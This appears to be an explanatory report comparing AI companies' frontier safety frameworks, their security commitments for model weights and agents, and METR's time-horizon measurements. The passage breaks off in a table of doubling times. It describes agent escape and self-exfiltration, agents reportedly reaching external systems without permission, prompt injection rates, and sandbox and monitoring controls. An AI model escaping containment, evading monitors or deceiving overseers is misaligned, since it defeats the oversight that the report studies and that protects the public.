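# Whether the security commitments of AI companies keep pace with their agents

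## What frameworks, agents and model weights are

A frontier safety framework is an AI company's published policy on which abilities it watches for in its strongest models and what protection each ability requires. "Frontier" models are the most capable models of the day. A dozen companies had such a policy by the end of 2025, among them OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and Microsoft. The policies have different titles, such as Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* and OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, and differ in detail, but almost all contain security commitments, which state how the company will protect its models, secrets and systems from theft, tampering or escape.

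The first of these commitments date from 2023, when most people knew AI models as chatbots. Companies now use their models to build agents, which are systems that use tools and take many steps towards a goal with little human direction. An agent is worth stealing, and it can also do things on a network that nobody asked it to do. To judge whether a company's security fits its agents, a reader needs to know what form the commitments take, what a thief would steal, and at what stage of a model's development or use the danger begins.

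### Where the frameworks came from

The Alignment Research Center, an American nonprofit, first suggested responsible scaling policies, as Anthropic acknowledged at the time of the UK's AI Safety Summit in 2023. The center's evaluation team, ARC Evals, later became METR, an independent organisation that measures what AI models can do. Anthropic published its own policy in September 2023 and says it was the first major AI company to do so.

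Anthropic modeled its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2023) on the biosafety levels that US laboratories use, which require stricter handling for more dangerous organisms. The policy defined similar safety levels for AI. At level 2, where Anthropic placed its then-current model Claude 2, it committed to security against opportunistic attackers. Level 3 was for models that substantially raise the risk of catastrophic misuse or show low-level autonomous abilities. At that level, non-state attackers should be unlikely to get the model, and states should be unable to get it without significant expense. Anthropic also committed to pause if its precautions did not keep up with its models.

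Anthropic acknowledged that the analogy with biosafety levels does not hold for the upper AI levels, which describe systems that nobody has built, whereas the top biosafety levels cover existing pathogens. It therefore left level 4 blank and promised to define that level's tests before it first trained a level 3 model. It has revised the policy several times since. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2024) summarizes the original as a commitment not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without measures that keep the risk "below acceptable levels".

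OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework (Beta)* (2023) followed on 18 December. OpenAI picked four areas to track (cybersecurity; chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats; persuasion; and model autonomy) and graded the risk in each from low to critical. It would score each model before and after safeguards. OpenAI could release a model to users if it scored medium or lower after safeguards, and could keep developing it if it scored high or lower. The security a model needed, though, depended on its score before safeguards. That makes sense, because a thief who copies a model has no reason to keep the safeguards.

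A few companies already had frameworks of this kind by May 2024. At the AI summit in Seoul that month, sixteen developers from several countries signed voluntary commitments to publish one, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the evidence by more than a hundred experts. Four more companies have joined since, according to METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), which compares the twelve frameworks that existed in December 2025. Eleven of the twelve, all but that of the South Korean company Naver, include measures to secure the model itself.

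### The if-then structure

Most frameworks center on a conditional promise to protect a model in specified ways if it has specified abilities. In the standard example, given by Bengio and colleagues, a company promises to add stronger security, deployment controls and real-time monitoring if it finds that its model can meaningfully help novices create and deploy chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. The described level of ability that triggers these protections is called a capability threshold.

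For this to work, a company has to describe the threshold, test the model against it, and put the protections in place before the model does any harm. Testing is the difficult step, because a careless test makes a model look weaker than it is, so seven of the twelve frameworks in METR's comparison include some promise to draw out a model's full abilities. Even a careful test can mislead, since models have become better at distinguishing tests from real use.

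Test results are also less clear-cut than the formula suggests. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2025) report in an *International AI Safety Report* update that during 2025 Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind each tested new models and could not rule out that these would help someone make biological weapons. All three applied stronger protections as a precaution. So the actual trigger was closer to "we can no longer show that the model can't do X". This is more cautious than the literal trigger, and it leaves a good deal to the company's judgement.

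### What there is to protect

A modern AI model is a network of simple processing units, and each connection between two units has a strength, which is a number. These numbers are the model weights. Training consists of adjusting them, over and over, until the network does its tasks well. To build a leading system from scratch now costs hundreds of millions of dollars, by the estimate of Bengio and colleagues, and the first phase of training alone occupies tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips for weeks or months. What comes out at the end is a set of files. Whoever copies the files has the model and can run it on other machines, out of the developer's reach. (Some companies publish their weights on purpose. For such "open-weight" models, protection against theft stops mattering on the day of release.)

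Model weights do nothing until someone runs them. Turning a model into an agent also requires scaffolding, the developers' term for software that gives the model a memory, a web browser, a computer to operate and a way to plan. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) defines an agent by what the model and scaffolding can do together: make plans, carry out multi-step tasks with uncertain outcomes, and act on their surroundings, for instance by creating files or delegating work to other agents, "with little to no human oversight".

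This means one set of weights can pose very different security problems. The problem changes when a model that could only return text to a chat window is given a command line and a staff member's password, although the files on the disk stay the same. *Frontier AI Safety and Governance 2026* (2026) counts agents as part of frontier AI for a similar reason, and treats tools, permissions and operating environments as factors that move the frontier. A company can therefore make its agent more dangerous by widening its permissions, without training anything.

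### The stages of a model's life

Developers train a model in two main phases. Pre-training gives it broad knowledge from vast amounts of text and other data. Post-training then shapes its behaviour, often by rewarding good outputs and penalising bad ones. Intermediate copies of the weights exist throughout training and could be stolen long before the model is finished. When a company trains a model to work as an agent, the model typically practises with real tools, so it already acts on computers during training.

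In the next stage, internal deployment, the company's own staff and systems use the model, often before any public release. This stage is the hardest for outsiders to observe, and Bengio and colleagues single it out as one where especially little is publicly known. The last stage is release. Customers usually get access through an app or a programming interface, while the weights stay on machines the developer controls. In practice the stages overlap, and companies retrain models that are already in use.

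The wording of a commitment determines which of these stages it covers. Under the second version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, a model at the "High" threshold must have safeguards that sufficiently minimise the risk before OpenAI deploys it. At "Critical", the company also requires safeguards during development, whether or not it plans a release. In a passage that METR reproduces, OpenAI calls for security controls during development even for High models. If a company requires a protection only for public release, it can use its agents internally without that protection for as long as it likes and still keep its commitment.

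### Theft, insiders and escape

"Security" in these documents covers three dangers that have different culprits and different remedies.

An outsider, whether a lone criminal or an intelligence service, may steal the model. These thieves differ so much in capability that RAND, an American research organisation, grades protection against theft on five levels.

An insider may leak the model or alter it. Employees have valid passwords, so defences against outsiders do little to stop them. In its 2023 policy, Anthropic promised to limit access to the weights to people whose jobs require it and to run a programme for detecting insider threats. Alteration gets less attention than leaking but may be harder to notice, because the company still has a working model. For example, an insider could plant hidden instructions during training that later give someone unauthorised control. California's law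 on frontier AI, Senate Bill 53, covers both acts by requiring large developers to describe how they secure unreleased weights from "unauthorized modification or transfer by internal or external parties".

The threat can also come from the agent being protected, which may leave the systems its developer gave it. The remedy is containment, meaning the isolation, permissions and monitoring that keep an agent within the systems it is allowed to use. Anthropic used the word more broadly in 2023. Its "containment risks" included both a stolen model and a model that "autonomously escapes during internal use", and it listed the measures for both as requirements for storing weights. That grouping was reasonable while escape was hypothetical, but it is harder to defend now that agents at OpenAI and Anthropic have reached external systems without permission, as both companies disclosed in 2026.

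Model weights are large files, so one sensible defence against theft is to restrict how much data can leave the machines that hold them. Microsoft expects to need physical limits of this kind for its riskiest models, according to the framework text that METR collected. If the weights fill one terabyte and the only line out carries one megabyte per second, copying them takes more than eleven days, which gives the security team a fair chance of noticing. But if an agent on the same network finds a flaw in another organisation's server, it could send that server a malicious two-kilobyte command in two thousandths of a second. The agent would then be operating on someone else's computer, even though the limit had worked as designed and the weights had not moved.

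Weight theft and agent containment would overlap if an agent tried to copy its own weights to an outside machine. The narrow line would then slow it down as it slows a human thief. But an agent can do harm outside its boundaries without copying its weights, so protection against theft can't replace containment. At the end of 2025, the frameworks did not yet fully reflect this. METR found nine elements common to them, including the security of weights but not the confinement of agents. Some companies address the problem through capability thresholds. Google DeepMind describes one for models that could undermine human control, and Magic, a smaller developer of coding models, has one for models that could replicate themselves.

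### Safeguards against misuse by customers

A large part of every framework is about stopping customers from using a model to do harm. Companies train models to refuse dangerous requests, filter what goes in and out, and close the accounts of people who abuse the service. These measures are not the subject here. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* also separates them from security, with one heading for safety mitigations and a separate chapter for security risk management. Evidence about one is poor evidence about the other, because a company may block nearly every request for help with a weapon and still store its weights carelessly.

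Safeguards against misuse depend on the security of the model weights, but not the reverse. METR points out that these safeguards work only as long as the developer keeps control of the weights, because anyone with a copy can remove the safeguards.

In a prompt injection, an attacker feeds a model text designed to get around its safeguards. The text can sit in a web page or email that an agent reads while doing its job, so an outsider can steer an agent that is already inside the company. Bengio and colleagues reported in their 2025 update that prompt injections against models released up to July 2025 succeeded about half the time when attackers had ten tries. Newer models may well resist these attacks better, but prompt injection belongs in any assessment of containment.

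### A promise kept and a promise that is enough

The question is therefore whether a given model had the promised protections in place on a given date, and whether they were enough for what the model could do. Evidence can settle this, at least in principle.

A statement that a company "has strong security" can't be checked unless it specifies the model and the date. Companies rewrite their frameworks, new models cross thresholds that older ones did not, and an agent's permissions can change from week to week.

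A company kept its promise if it had restricted access to the weights by the day its model crossed the threshold. But the company holds the proof, and Bengio and colleagues note that no standardised external audits exist. The record on earlier voluntary pledges is a reason to want such audits. A study cited in their 2025 update found that AI companies had fulfilled those pledges unevenly and had done worst on the security of model weights.

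It is harder to judge whether a promise was enough, and even perfect compliance does not show that it was. Under Anthropic's level 3 standard of 2023, for example, a state could steal the weights only at significant expense, so a company could meet the standard in full and still lose its weights to a state willing to pay. A company that installs a promised control three months late has broken its promise, but the delay may have no consequences if its model could do little harm in those months.

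Judging whether protection is enough also requires a standard, but METR noted in the March 2025 edition of its comparison that there is no consensus on an acceptable level of risk. Aviation and nuclear power often use explicit numbers, which frontier frameworks typically lack. The remaining option is to compare the strength of the protection with that of whatever it must withstand, whether a foreign intelligence service or the company's own agent.

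OpenAI included one such comparison in its first framework. It listed being able to "self-exfiltrate under current prevailing security", meaning to copy itself out past the defences in place, among the abilities that would put a model at the critical level of autonomy. A model can reach that threshold by becoming more capable, or without changing at all if the company's defences weaken.

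## What the companies have promised

Frameworks mix promises with forecasts, hopes and descriptions of current practice, sometimes within one paragraph. A reader who wants to know whether a company kept its word has to pick out the promises and restate each one as a claim that could turn out false. Seven questions do most of this work:

- What triggers the protection: a test result, a suspicion, or a decision by managers?
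- Which attacker does it have to stop?
- What exactly does the company promise? It may be a control (two people must approve any copying of the weights), an outcome (criminals can't get them) or only a document.
- By what stage must it be in place: training, internal deployment or release?
- Who decides that the protection is good enough?
- Who verifies it, and does the company control them?
- What lets the company out?

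If a company promises to "apply appropriate security to our most capable models", no event could break the promise, because it doesn't say what security is appropriate or when it must be in place. The company could instead promise that, from the day its tests show that a model can break into a hardened network, no single employee can copy that model's weights. An auditor could check this by dating the test result, asking an employee to try to copy the weights, and recording what happens.

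METR's comparison of company frameworks helps readers find the relevant passages. It lists nine common elements: capability thresholds, security of model weights, deployment safeguards, conditions for halting deployment, conditions for halting development, full elicitation of a model's abilities, the timing of tests, accountability, and rules for updating the policy. Two companies can share an element and still promise very different things, so the questions have to be about individual clauses.

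### Which text counts

Anthropic's current policy appears to be version 3.4 of its *Responsible Scaling Policy*, effective 8 July 2026. It is the fifth version in under five months. The policy comes with a Frontier Safety Roadmap, whose goals Anthropic describes as "not hard commitments", and with Risk Reports, which the company promises to publish every three to six months.

The second version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* dates from April 2025. In May 2026 the company added a *Frontier Governance Framework* for legal purposes, but said that the older document "remains the foundation" of its approach (OpenAI, 2026). OpenAI is now rewriting the *Preparedness Framework*, as Constantin (2026) reported on 18 August in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*.

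OpenAI does not seem to have published the rewritten framework by late November. On 1 September, its *Path to Astra* still used the existing framework to designate the model Astra as Critical in cybersecurity. Four weeks later, the company wrote in *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* that it was "working on a framework to codify these practices". On 5 November it gave another model the same Critical rating, according to CNA's *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Cyber with 'Critical' cybersecurity rating*. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published on 18 November, explains the company's safeguards stage by stage, but it is a web post with no stated procedure for changing it. So the April 2025 framework still stands, and much of the interesting detail is outside it.

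This report uses the third version of Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework*, from September 2025. The texts it uses for Meta, Microsoft, Amazon and xAI also date from 2025. Any later revisions replace these texts, so the comparison should include their dates.

### Anthropic: keep what exists, and report changes

Anthropic sets out its policy in a three-column table. The left column lists capability thresholds, the middle column lists what the company expects to do regardless of its rivals, and the right column lists recommendations for the whole industry. Anthropic says it cannot commit to following these recommendations unilaterally. The stronger security measures are in the right column, so a reader who skims the table could easily mistake them for promises.

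The summary below covers the plan for models that could significantly help someone with basic technical training make a chemical or biological weapon. Bold marks testable words, and italics mark words that are not testable as written.

Anthropic has said it will keep its ASL-3 protections, which include security controls, at least as robust as they are now. Specific measures may change, and the company says it will publish updates in its Risk Reports. It expects to keep meeting the industry criteria but says it cannot guarantee this.

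"ASL-3" is Anthropic's name for the set of protections it switched on in May 2025. With those protections as the baseline, the clause implies that every control that guarded the weights at that time still works or that Anthropic has replaced it with something at least as strong, and that Anthropic disclosed any replacements in a Risk Report. Anyone can look for the disclosures, but checking the controls requires inside access.

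To check a company's security commitments, an inspector would need a list of them. Anthropic (2026) still has one on its policy page, written in October 2024 when the protections were still plans. Some entries are quite exact. Access to the model weights would be temporary and require a hardware authentication device, a justification and another employee's approval. Every employee's computer would run only approved software. The company would plant fake model weights as bait for intruders. Anthropic labeled the list "non-binding", so an inspector could use it as a guide but not to prove that the company broke a commitment.

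The word "robust" is hard to apply even with a list. If Anthropic drops the two-person rule and installs better monitoring, two competent engineers could disagree about whether protection has gone up or down, and nothing in the clause would settle it.

The clause doesn't specify any attackers either. The ASL-3 security standard does, and in May 2025 Anthropic changed a footnote to exclude "sophisticated insiders" from those the standard must stop. Previously it had excluded only highly sophisticated insiders whom a state had compromised. Version 3.4 does not reverse the change. Anthropic reasoned that the weapons threat comes from large numbers of people using an unguarded model, which is more likely to happen through a universal jailbreak (a trick that defeats the safeguards for every kind of request) than through theft. It also judged that few employees could steal the model. This reasoning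 is sensible for the weapons threat but has little bearing on the threat from a rival state that wants the model for its own research.

The industry column is much more demanding. Anthropic recommends security "roughly in line with RAND SL4", the second-highest level on RAND's scale, for models that could replace scarce experts in designing new biological weapons and for models that automate AI research. For models that automate AI research, it adds that even malicious insiders with the highest access, including the chief executive, should be unable to cause catastrophe. In its own plan for those models, Anthropic instead promises ambitious security research projects and central logs of all critical AI development, which AI would analyze for threats. These measures are useful, but completing a research project on stopping the world's best-resourced attackers doesn't guarantee that a company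 can stop them.

The chief executive and a designated Responsible Scaling Officer decide whether the risk assessment is adequate. They then inform the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body of outside trustees. If the decision relies heavily on the argument that rivals' models pose similar risks, the board and the Trust must approve it.

The policy has become more specific about verification, and an outsider can check most of what it promises there. About once a year, a third party will review whether Anthropic followed its main procedures, but not whether the results were good. Anthropic also promises a full external review of a Risk Report if the report covers a "highly capable" model and has significant redactions. Those reviewers cannot have a financial interest in the company, they see everything the law allows them to see, and Anthropic will ask them to publish their comments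 within 30 days.

The weak spot in Anthropic's promise of external review is the condition that triggers it. A model counts as highly capable if Anthropic concludes that it crosses the threshold for automated AI research, and one way to meet that threshold is to "observe or expect" a doubling in the pace of AI progress. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) quotes Anthropic telling investors on 10 November that it had met the threshold because of what it expects from future models. A day earlier, Anthropic had written that its newest released model did not meet the threshold. Whether the promise now applies is open to argument, because the company has met the threshold but the promise depends on a particular model crossing it, and Anthropic makes that judgment itself.

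### OpenAI: "sufficiently minimize"

OpenAI tracks three areas: biological and chemical capabilities, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. Its central clause, condensed, has this form:

A model that reaches High capability must have safeguards in place before deployment that sufficiently minimize the risk of severe harm, and a model that reaches Critical capability must also have them during development.

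The stages are the best part of this clause because a reader can put dates on them. The triggers are also fairly good. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* defines a model as Critical in cybersecurity if, with the right tools and access, it can find unknown flaws and work out ways to exploit them across many well-protected systems, without a person guiding each step. People can disagree about what counts as "many" and "well-protected", but testers could check whether a model has this ability.

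It is unclear whether the duty to have Critical safeguards begins when a model gains the ability or when the company designates it Critical. On 18 August, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* reported preliminary evidence that Astra might meet the threshold, and the company made the designation two weeks later. If the duty begins with the ability, OpenAI needed the safeguards before it knew that it needed them, but if it begins with the designation, the company controls the start date. Someone testing the promise should check which safeguards were running on the earliest date that OpenAI had evidence Astra might meet the threshold.

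Nobody can test whether OpenAI's safeguards "sufficiently minimize" risk. OpenAI's announcement *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (April 2025) advertised stronger requirements for what the phrase means in practice. A critical essay from the same month, *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, conceded that the new text was more sensibly structured, but objected that the sections on safeguards set no level of assurance, so the document "isn't much of a commitment". The complaint is fair, because a company can name a dozen controls without saying whether they have to stop nine attacks in ten or all but one in a million.

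Three groups within OpenAI share responsibility for its safeguards. The Safety Advisory Group reviews them and makes a recommendation, the company's leadership decides, and a safety and security committee of the board oversees the result. OpenAI may adjust its requirements if another developer releases a high-risk model without comparable safeguards. It says it would first confirm that the risk landscape had really changed, acknowledge the adjustment publicly, and still keep its safeguards more protective than the other developer's. The public acknowledgement is a testable and useful condition because it would at least stop OpenAI from lowering its standard in silence.

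A reader can combine these details into one fairly specific claim: on every day since OpenAI first had evidence that Astra might be Critical, the safeguards that the Safety Advisory Group had approved for that level were in operation on every system running the model. An auditor could check this against the group's minutes and the system logs.

### Google DeepMind: a public scale, and the word "recommended"

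Google DeepMind calls its thresholds critical capability levels and pairs many of them with a rung on RAND's scale. For a model that gives significant help to cyberattackers, the clause amounts to this:

> For models at **this capability level**, Google DeepMind *recommends* that developers protect the weights with security *generally aligned* with **RAND SL2**.

This answers the question about attackers better than the corresponding clauses from Anthropic and OpenAI, because RAND has published what each level should withstand. SL2, for example, should withstand opportunistic professional criminals who aren't targeting the company in particular. Outsiders can also see how the requirements rise, since Google DeepMind recommends SL3 for models that substantially accelerate AI research and SL4 for models that could automate it.

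But the company presents these levels as recommendations for the whole field, and it notes that its own adoption may depend on whether others adopt similar protections. So a reader can't infer that Google DeepMind's weights have SL2 security today. The phrase "generally aligned" weakens the clause further, since a lab could lack several of RAND's controls and still claim general alignment. If Google DeepMind instead committed to holding these weights at SL2 and listed the controls it lacks, it would have one of the most checkable security commitments in the industry.

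The company promises to review its safety case before it releases a model that has reached a relevant level. In September 2025 it extended these reviews to large-scale internal use of models that reach the AI research levels. Its own governance bodies approve the result.

### The other four, and a comparison

Meta's February 2025 framework starts with a list of catastrophic outcomes, such as the automated compromise of a well-defended corporate network. The company assesses whether its model would uniquely enable any of them. If the risk is high, Meta won't release the model and limits access to a core research team. If the risk is critical, Meta stops development and protects the model against theft as far as is technically feasible and commercially practicable. The commercial condition is unusually explicit, and it exempts Meta from any control that costs too much.

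xAI names its attacker in a single phrase. Its August 2025 framework claims security sufficient to keep critical model information from a motivated non-state actor, which makes no claim about governments. Microsoft, in February 2025, promised protection against most cybercrime groups and insiders for models it rates High. It was candid that the practices needed for the Critical level still had to mature. Amazon, in the same month, undertook not to deploy a model above its thresholds without "appropriate" safeguards, and described the general security of its cloud services at some length.

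| Framework | What triggers protection | Attacker named | Due by | Way out | An agent's own actions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, July 2026 | Weapons help, sabotage risk, automated AI research | None in its own plan; roughly SL4 in industry advice | Continuous | No guarantees; may deviate and report it | Logs, monitoring and risk reports |
| OpenAI, April 2025 | High or Critical in three areas | No graded attacker | High: deployment. Critical: development too | May adjust if a rival releases without safeguards | Safeguards against misalignment in internal use |
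| Google DeepMind, September 2025 | Critical capability levels | SL2 to SL4 | Release; some internal use | Levels are recommendations | Threshold for undermining human control |
| Meta, February 2025 | Model would uniquely enable a listed catastrophe | None | High: release. Critical: development | "Commercially practicable" | None |
| xAI, August 2025 | Applies generally | Motivated non-state actor | Unstated | "Appropriate" standards | A limit on a dishonesty score |
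| Microsoft, February 2025 | High or Critical rating | Most cybercrime groups and insiders | Deployment | Critical level left for later | Tracks autonomy as an ability |
| Amazon, February 2025 | Three capability thresholds | No graded attacker | Deployment | "Appropriate" safeguards | Tracks automated AI research as an ability |

The column on attackers contains the least information. Only Google DeepMind uses a public scale throughout. When companies name an attacker in a promise about their own systems, it is nearly always a criminal, and few have promised in writing to keep out a determined state.

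### Theft, and agents acting on their own

Most of the measures in the table guard against theft. Restricted access, approved software and bait files are all designed for a person who wants to take the model out, which a misbehaving agent may not need to do.

Anthropic's policy covers agents in the table row on misaligned AI in high-stakes settings, where "misaligned" means that a model pursues goals its developers did not intend. The row applies to systems that people rely on heavily, that have access to sensitive assets, and that could plausibly carry out sabotage. The policy gives AI companies' own internal systems as the nearest example. In the industry column, Anthropic calls for compartments, code review and monitoring of what the AI does. In its own plan, Anthropic promises to describe its models' capabilities, its monitoring and the level of risk in its Risk Reports, but it states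 no limit on what an agent may access.

Disclosure has some force because another rule in the policy requires Anthropic to keep its practice in line with any protection a Risk Report describes, or else record and report any noteworthy deviation. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), from August, describes the security of model weights, sandboxing (running an agent in an isolated environment) during training and evaluation, and sandboxing and blocking during internal deployment, and each description can be tested against the company's practice. Anthropic could relax a sandbox in October, for example, but it would breach the policy if it left the change out of its next report.

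This is weaker than Anthropic's earlier commitment. Its first policy required stricter protection once a model could survive and replicate without human help. In October 2024 it made that ability a "checkpoint", which instead prompts more testing and faster preparation. Anthropic explained that the ability, at the level it had first set, did not warrant the stricter standard. That may have been true of the models of 2024, but the change removed the only automatic link between an agent's autonomy and the security around it.

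Anthropic has a separate compliance framework for its legal duties. Nathan Calvin, an AI policy advocate, objects that it has no binding provisions on internal deployments, according to thezvi's *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*. If he is right, Anthropic's obligations to the public about the agents it runs in-house come almost entirely from its voluntary policy.

OpenAI's April 2025 framework covers misalignment during internal deployment. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* called this a large improvement on the first version, which had a single sentence on alignment, but judged the proposed safeguards inadequate. The detailed promises came in the November 2026 post. According to a Japanese press report, 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026), OpenAI divides a model's life into research, internal deployment and external deployment, and relies on different protections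 in each.

During research, OpenAI doesn't yet trust a model's alignment, so it depends on isolation. It trains frontier models without internet access, behind a sandbox, a virtual machine and a network boundary. If monitoring detects that a model has reached the internet, the system automatically alerts security staff and stops the job. A central control can halt a model's output within 35 seconds of an instruction, even if a researcher's own program has no stop function. OpenAI also tests the isolation by having teams of its strongest models try to break out, since they are roughly the kind of attacker it has to contain.

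Isolation mostly ends once employees start using the model for real work, because the model can then access the internet and the company's Slack messages, source code and internal infrastructure. OpenAI calls this a large change in risk. It requires alignment tests before this stage, monitors all use, and by default requires staff who use its coding agent to have a second system review risky actions. The strongest containment therefore applies before the model gets the access that makes it dangerous to the company.

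The 35-second promise is easy to test by giving the order to stop and timing how long the output continues. But the promise covers only the time after someone gives the order. It doesn't limit how long the company can take to notice that it should give one.

Google DeepMind plans to respond mainly with monitoring when a model reaches its threshold for undermining human control. Microsoft and Amazon track abilities that matter for agents, such as autonomy or automated research, but mostly respond with protections against theft and misuse. Meta's 2025 text covers only what people might do with a model. xAI sets an unusual limit for deployment: on a published test of whether models lie under pressure, the model must be dishonest in fewer than half of cases. Anyone with access to the model can check this, but a model that passes could still be dishonest in 49% of cases.

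### What the scoring studies measured

Several groups have graded the frameworks. Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) made the most detailed assessment in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier AI Safety Frameworks*, written mainly at SaferAI, which rates AI companies' risk management. They scored twelve frameworks on 65 weighted criteria adapted from practice in fields such as aviation, nuclear power and finance. The criteria cover how a company identifies, analyzes and treats risks, and who governs the process. For each company and criterion, they gave supporting quotations and reasons so that others could check the scores.

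Scores ranged from 8% for Cohere to 34% for Anthropic, with a median of 18%. The researchers calculated that a company matching the best score achieved on each criterion would get 51%, almost triple the median.

| Part of risk management | Best practices combined | Median company |
|---|---|---|
| Governance | 75% | 20% |
| Treatment of risks | 54% | 21% |
| Identification of risks | 47% | 16% |
| Analysis and evaluation | 28% | 17% |

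The gaps suggest two different problems. In governance, most companies could improve a lot by copying a competitor. Seven of the twelve scored zero on internal audit, and the median score for having a dedicated executive risk officer was also zero, since only Anthropic documented a similar post. Other industries solved these governance problems long ago. In risk analysis, even the companies' best practices combined would score poorly, and Stelling and colleagues suggest that the methods may still be under development. Every company scored below 25% on stating how much risk it will accept, a level that phrases like "sufficiently minimize" leave unspecified. Measures against loss of control were also badly underdeveloped, and companies typically described research directions instead of protections.

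Stelling and colleagues graded the companies' documents, and they caution that a written commitment may not match practice, that they scored whether a commitment is present more than how good it is, and that the scoring involves judgement. A company with excellent security but a brief framework would score badly. The scores are from 2025, and Anthropic has since rewritten the policy that received 34%. The new policy includes external review, which should raise its score, but the loss of the old pledge to pause should lower it.

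The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on AI risk, publishes an AI Safety Index in which a panel of experts gives companies letter grades. Stelling and colleagues describe an earlier edition as covering 33 indicators across six domains, which is much broader than a study of safety frameworks alone. In the July 2026 edition, the grades for safety frameworks ranged from B- to F. That edition used evidence only up to 3 June, before Anthropic released the current version of its framework and before the breakouts by OpenAI's agents that led OpenAI to announce a rewrite of its own.

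The two studies used different standards, so a third of the marks in one and a B- in the other need not be inconsistent. Stelling and colleagues measured companies against what a nuclear operator might have to show, while the letter grade is a panel's overall judgement. Neither result shows whether an intruder could steal a particular model. The results are most useful for identifying which clauses are missing.

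### The argument over flexible wording

Companies have real reasons to avoid exact promises, as Anthropic's record shows. Its first policy required a round of tests every three months. In October 2024 it admitted that it had finished one round three days late. It then extended the interval to six months because, it said, the shorter schedule had pushed staff to test often at the expense of testing well. The same policy also required a safety buffer, set at a sixfold increase in scale, so that tests would give warning well before a model became dangerous. Anthropic found that nobody could predict models' abilities reliably enough to support such a figure, and dropped the figure.

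Anthropic's May 2025 policy still promised not to train or deploy a dangerous model without adequate measures. By 2026 the company had concluded that fixed lists of controls for future models were "overly rigid", and it now prefers to state what a developer should be able to argue and which attackers the argument should cover. It adds that if a careful developer stops while careless ones carry on, the careless ones set the pace. A company that publishes its full defences also shows attackers what they have to get past.

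Stelling and colleagues object that the flexibility extends to the largest decisions, including whether to pause. For these, most companies write "may consider" or "as appropriate" and leave it unclear who has the final say. Several measure their risk relative to competitors, which could let the whole field loosen its standards together. Some revisions weakened earlier promises without a clear justification. Stelling and colleagues conclude that current frameworks work better for a company's own planning than for holding it to account.

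Anthropic's late tests are evidence for both sides. The three-month rule may well have been a bad one, but the lapse was visible only because the rule set a specific interval. If the policy had required only "regular" testing, Anthropic would have had no lapse to admit and would not have publicly explained the change.

A company could resolve much of the dispute by being flexible about means and strict about results. It could keep its controls private, change them every week, and still promise that an outside team with a stated budget and a stated number of weeks will fail to reach the weights. It could make the same kind of promise about its agents, with the agent as the attacker. Such a promise would reveal little to thieves and would need less revision than a list of controls as technology changes, although someone would have to raise the budget as attackers improve. It would not resolve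 Anthropic's point about competition, because a strict result is expensive and a rival may decline to pay for it.

The companies can write precisely about security. Anthropic published its rule about hardware keys and a second employee's approval, and OpenAI published its 35-second figure. But both statements are outside the companies' frameworks, one under the label "non-binding" and the other in a web post. The frameworks themselves use vaguer terms such as "robust" and "sufficiently minimize". When OpenAI's rewrite appears, the quickest way to judge it will be to check whether it includes the 35-second figure.

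## Measuring how capable the agents are

Most of the commitments above take effect when someone concludes that a model has a particular capability, so an assessor needs to know how people reach those conclusions. METR times people on software tasks and uses those times to estimate how long a task an agent can complete. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body, has agents attack computers set up for the purpose. Developers also test and rate their own models. None of these results directly shows whether an agent could breach a particular company's defences.

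### METR's time horizon

An agent's time horizon is the length of task it completes at a stated success rate, usually 50%, measured by the time a skilled person needs. A ten-hour horizon therefore does not mean that the agent works for ten hours. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, which explains the method, reports that agents are typically several times faster than people on tasks they complete.

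METR starts with tasks that a program can score automatically, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. It pays professionals with about five years' experience on average to do them as fast as they can, and takes the geometric mean of the successful times. Some tasks have no reliable human time, so METR uses estimates for those. The agent then gets six tries at each task, and METR fits a curve to the results:

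p = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^b)

Here p is the chance of success, t is the human time for the task, h is the 50% horizon (the value of t at which p is one half), and b sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. Setting p to 0.8 gives the 80% horizon, which is h divided by 4^(1/b). For example, if b is 0.8, an agent with a 50% horizon of ten hours has an 80% horizon of about an hour and three quarters.

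Which success rate to look at depends on the consequences of failure. A company that lets an agent repair its servers needs a high rate, while a low one is enough for an attacker who can retry without penalty. Ten independent tries at a 30% chance produce at least one success 97% of the time, but tries at the same task are rarely independent. On tasks of 90 minutes to three hours, METR found that GPT-5 always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third, and had mixed results on the rest, which are the only tasks where retrying helps.

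METR introduced the measure in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), which put OpenAI's o3 at around 110 minutes. Cotra, who works at METR, gives the figures for two Claude models in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (2026). Lee gives the comparison with GPT-5.2 in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (2026). The newest value is second-hand, from Faisal's *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (2026), which cites the news site The Information. That value is based on a new set of tasks that METR released on 20 November.

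| Model | Date | 50% time horizon |
|---|---|---|
| o3 | April 2025 | About 110 minutes |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 2 hours 17 minutes, or about 3 hours in Lee's list |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | About 5 hours |
| GPT-5.2 | December 2025 | About 6 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | About 12 hours |
| Claude Mythos Preview (early version) | May 2026 | 16 hours or more |
| GPT-6 Astra | September 2026 | About a working week |

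METR changed its tasks in January 2026 as well, which probably explains the two figures for GPT-5.

### Why the doubling times disagree

Published doubling times for the horizon range from 89 days to about seven months. The horizon would grow seventeenfold in a year at the fastest rate and threefold at the slowest.

| Estimate | Doubling time | Growth in a year |
|---|---|---|
| METR's original paper, models since 2019 | About 7 months | 3 times |
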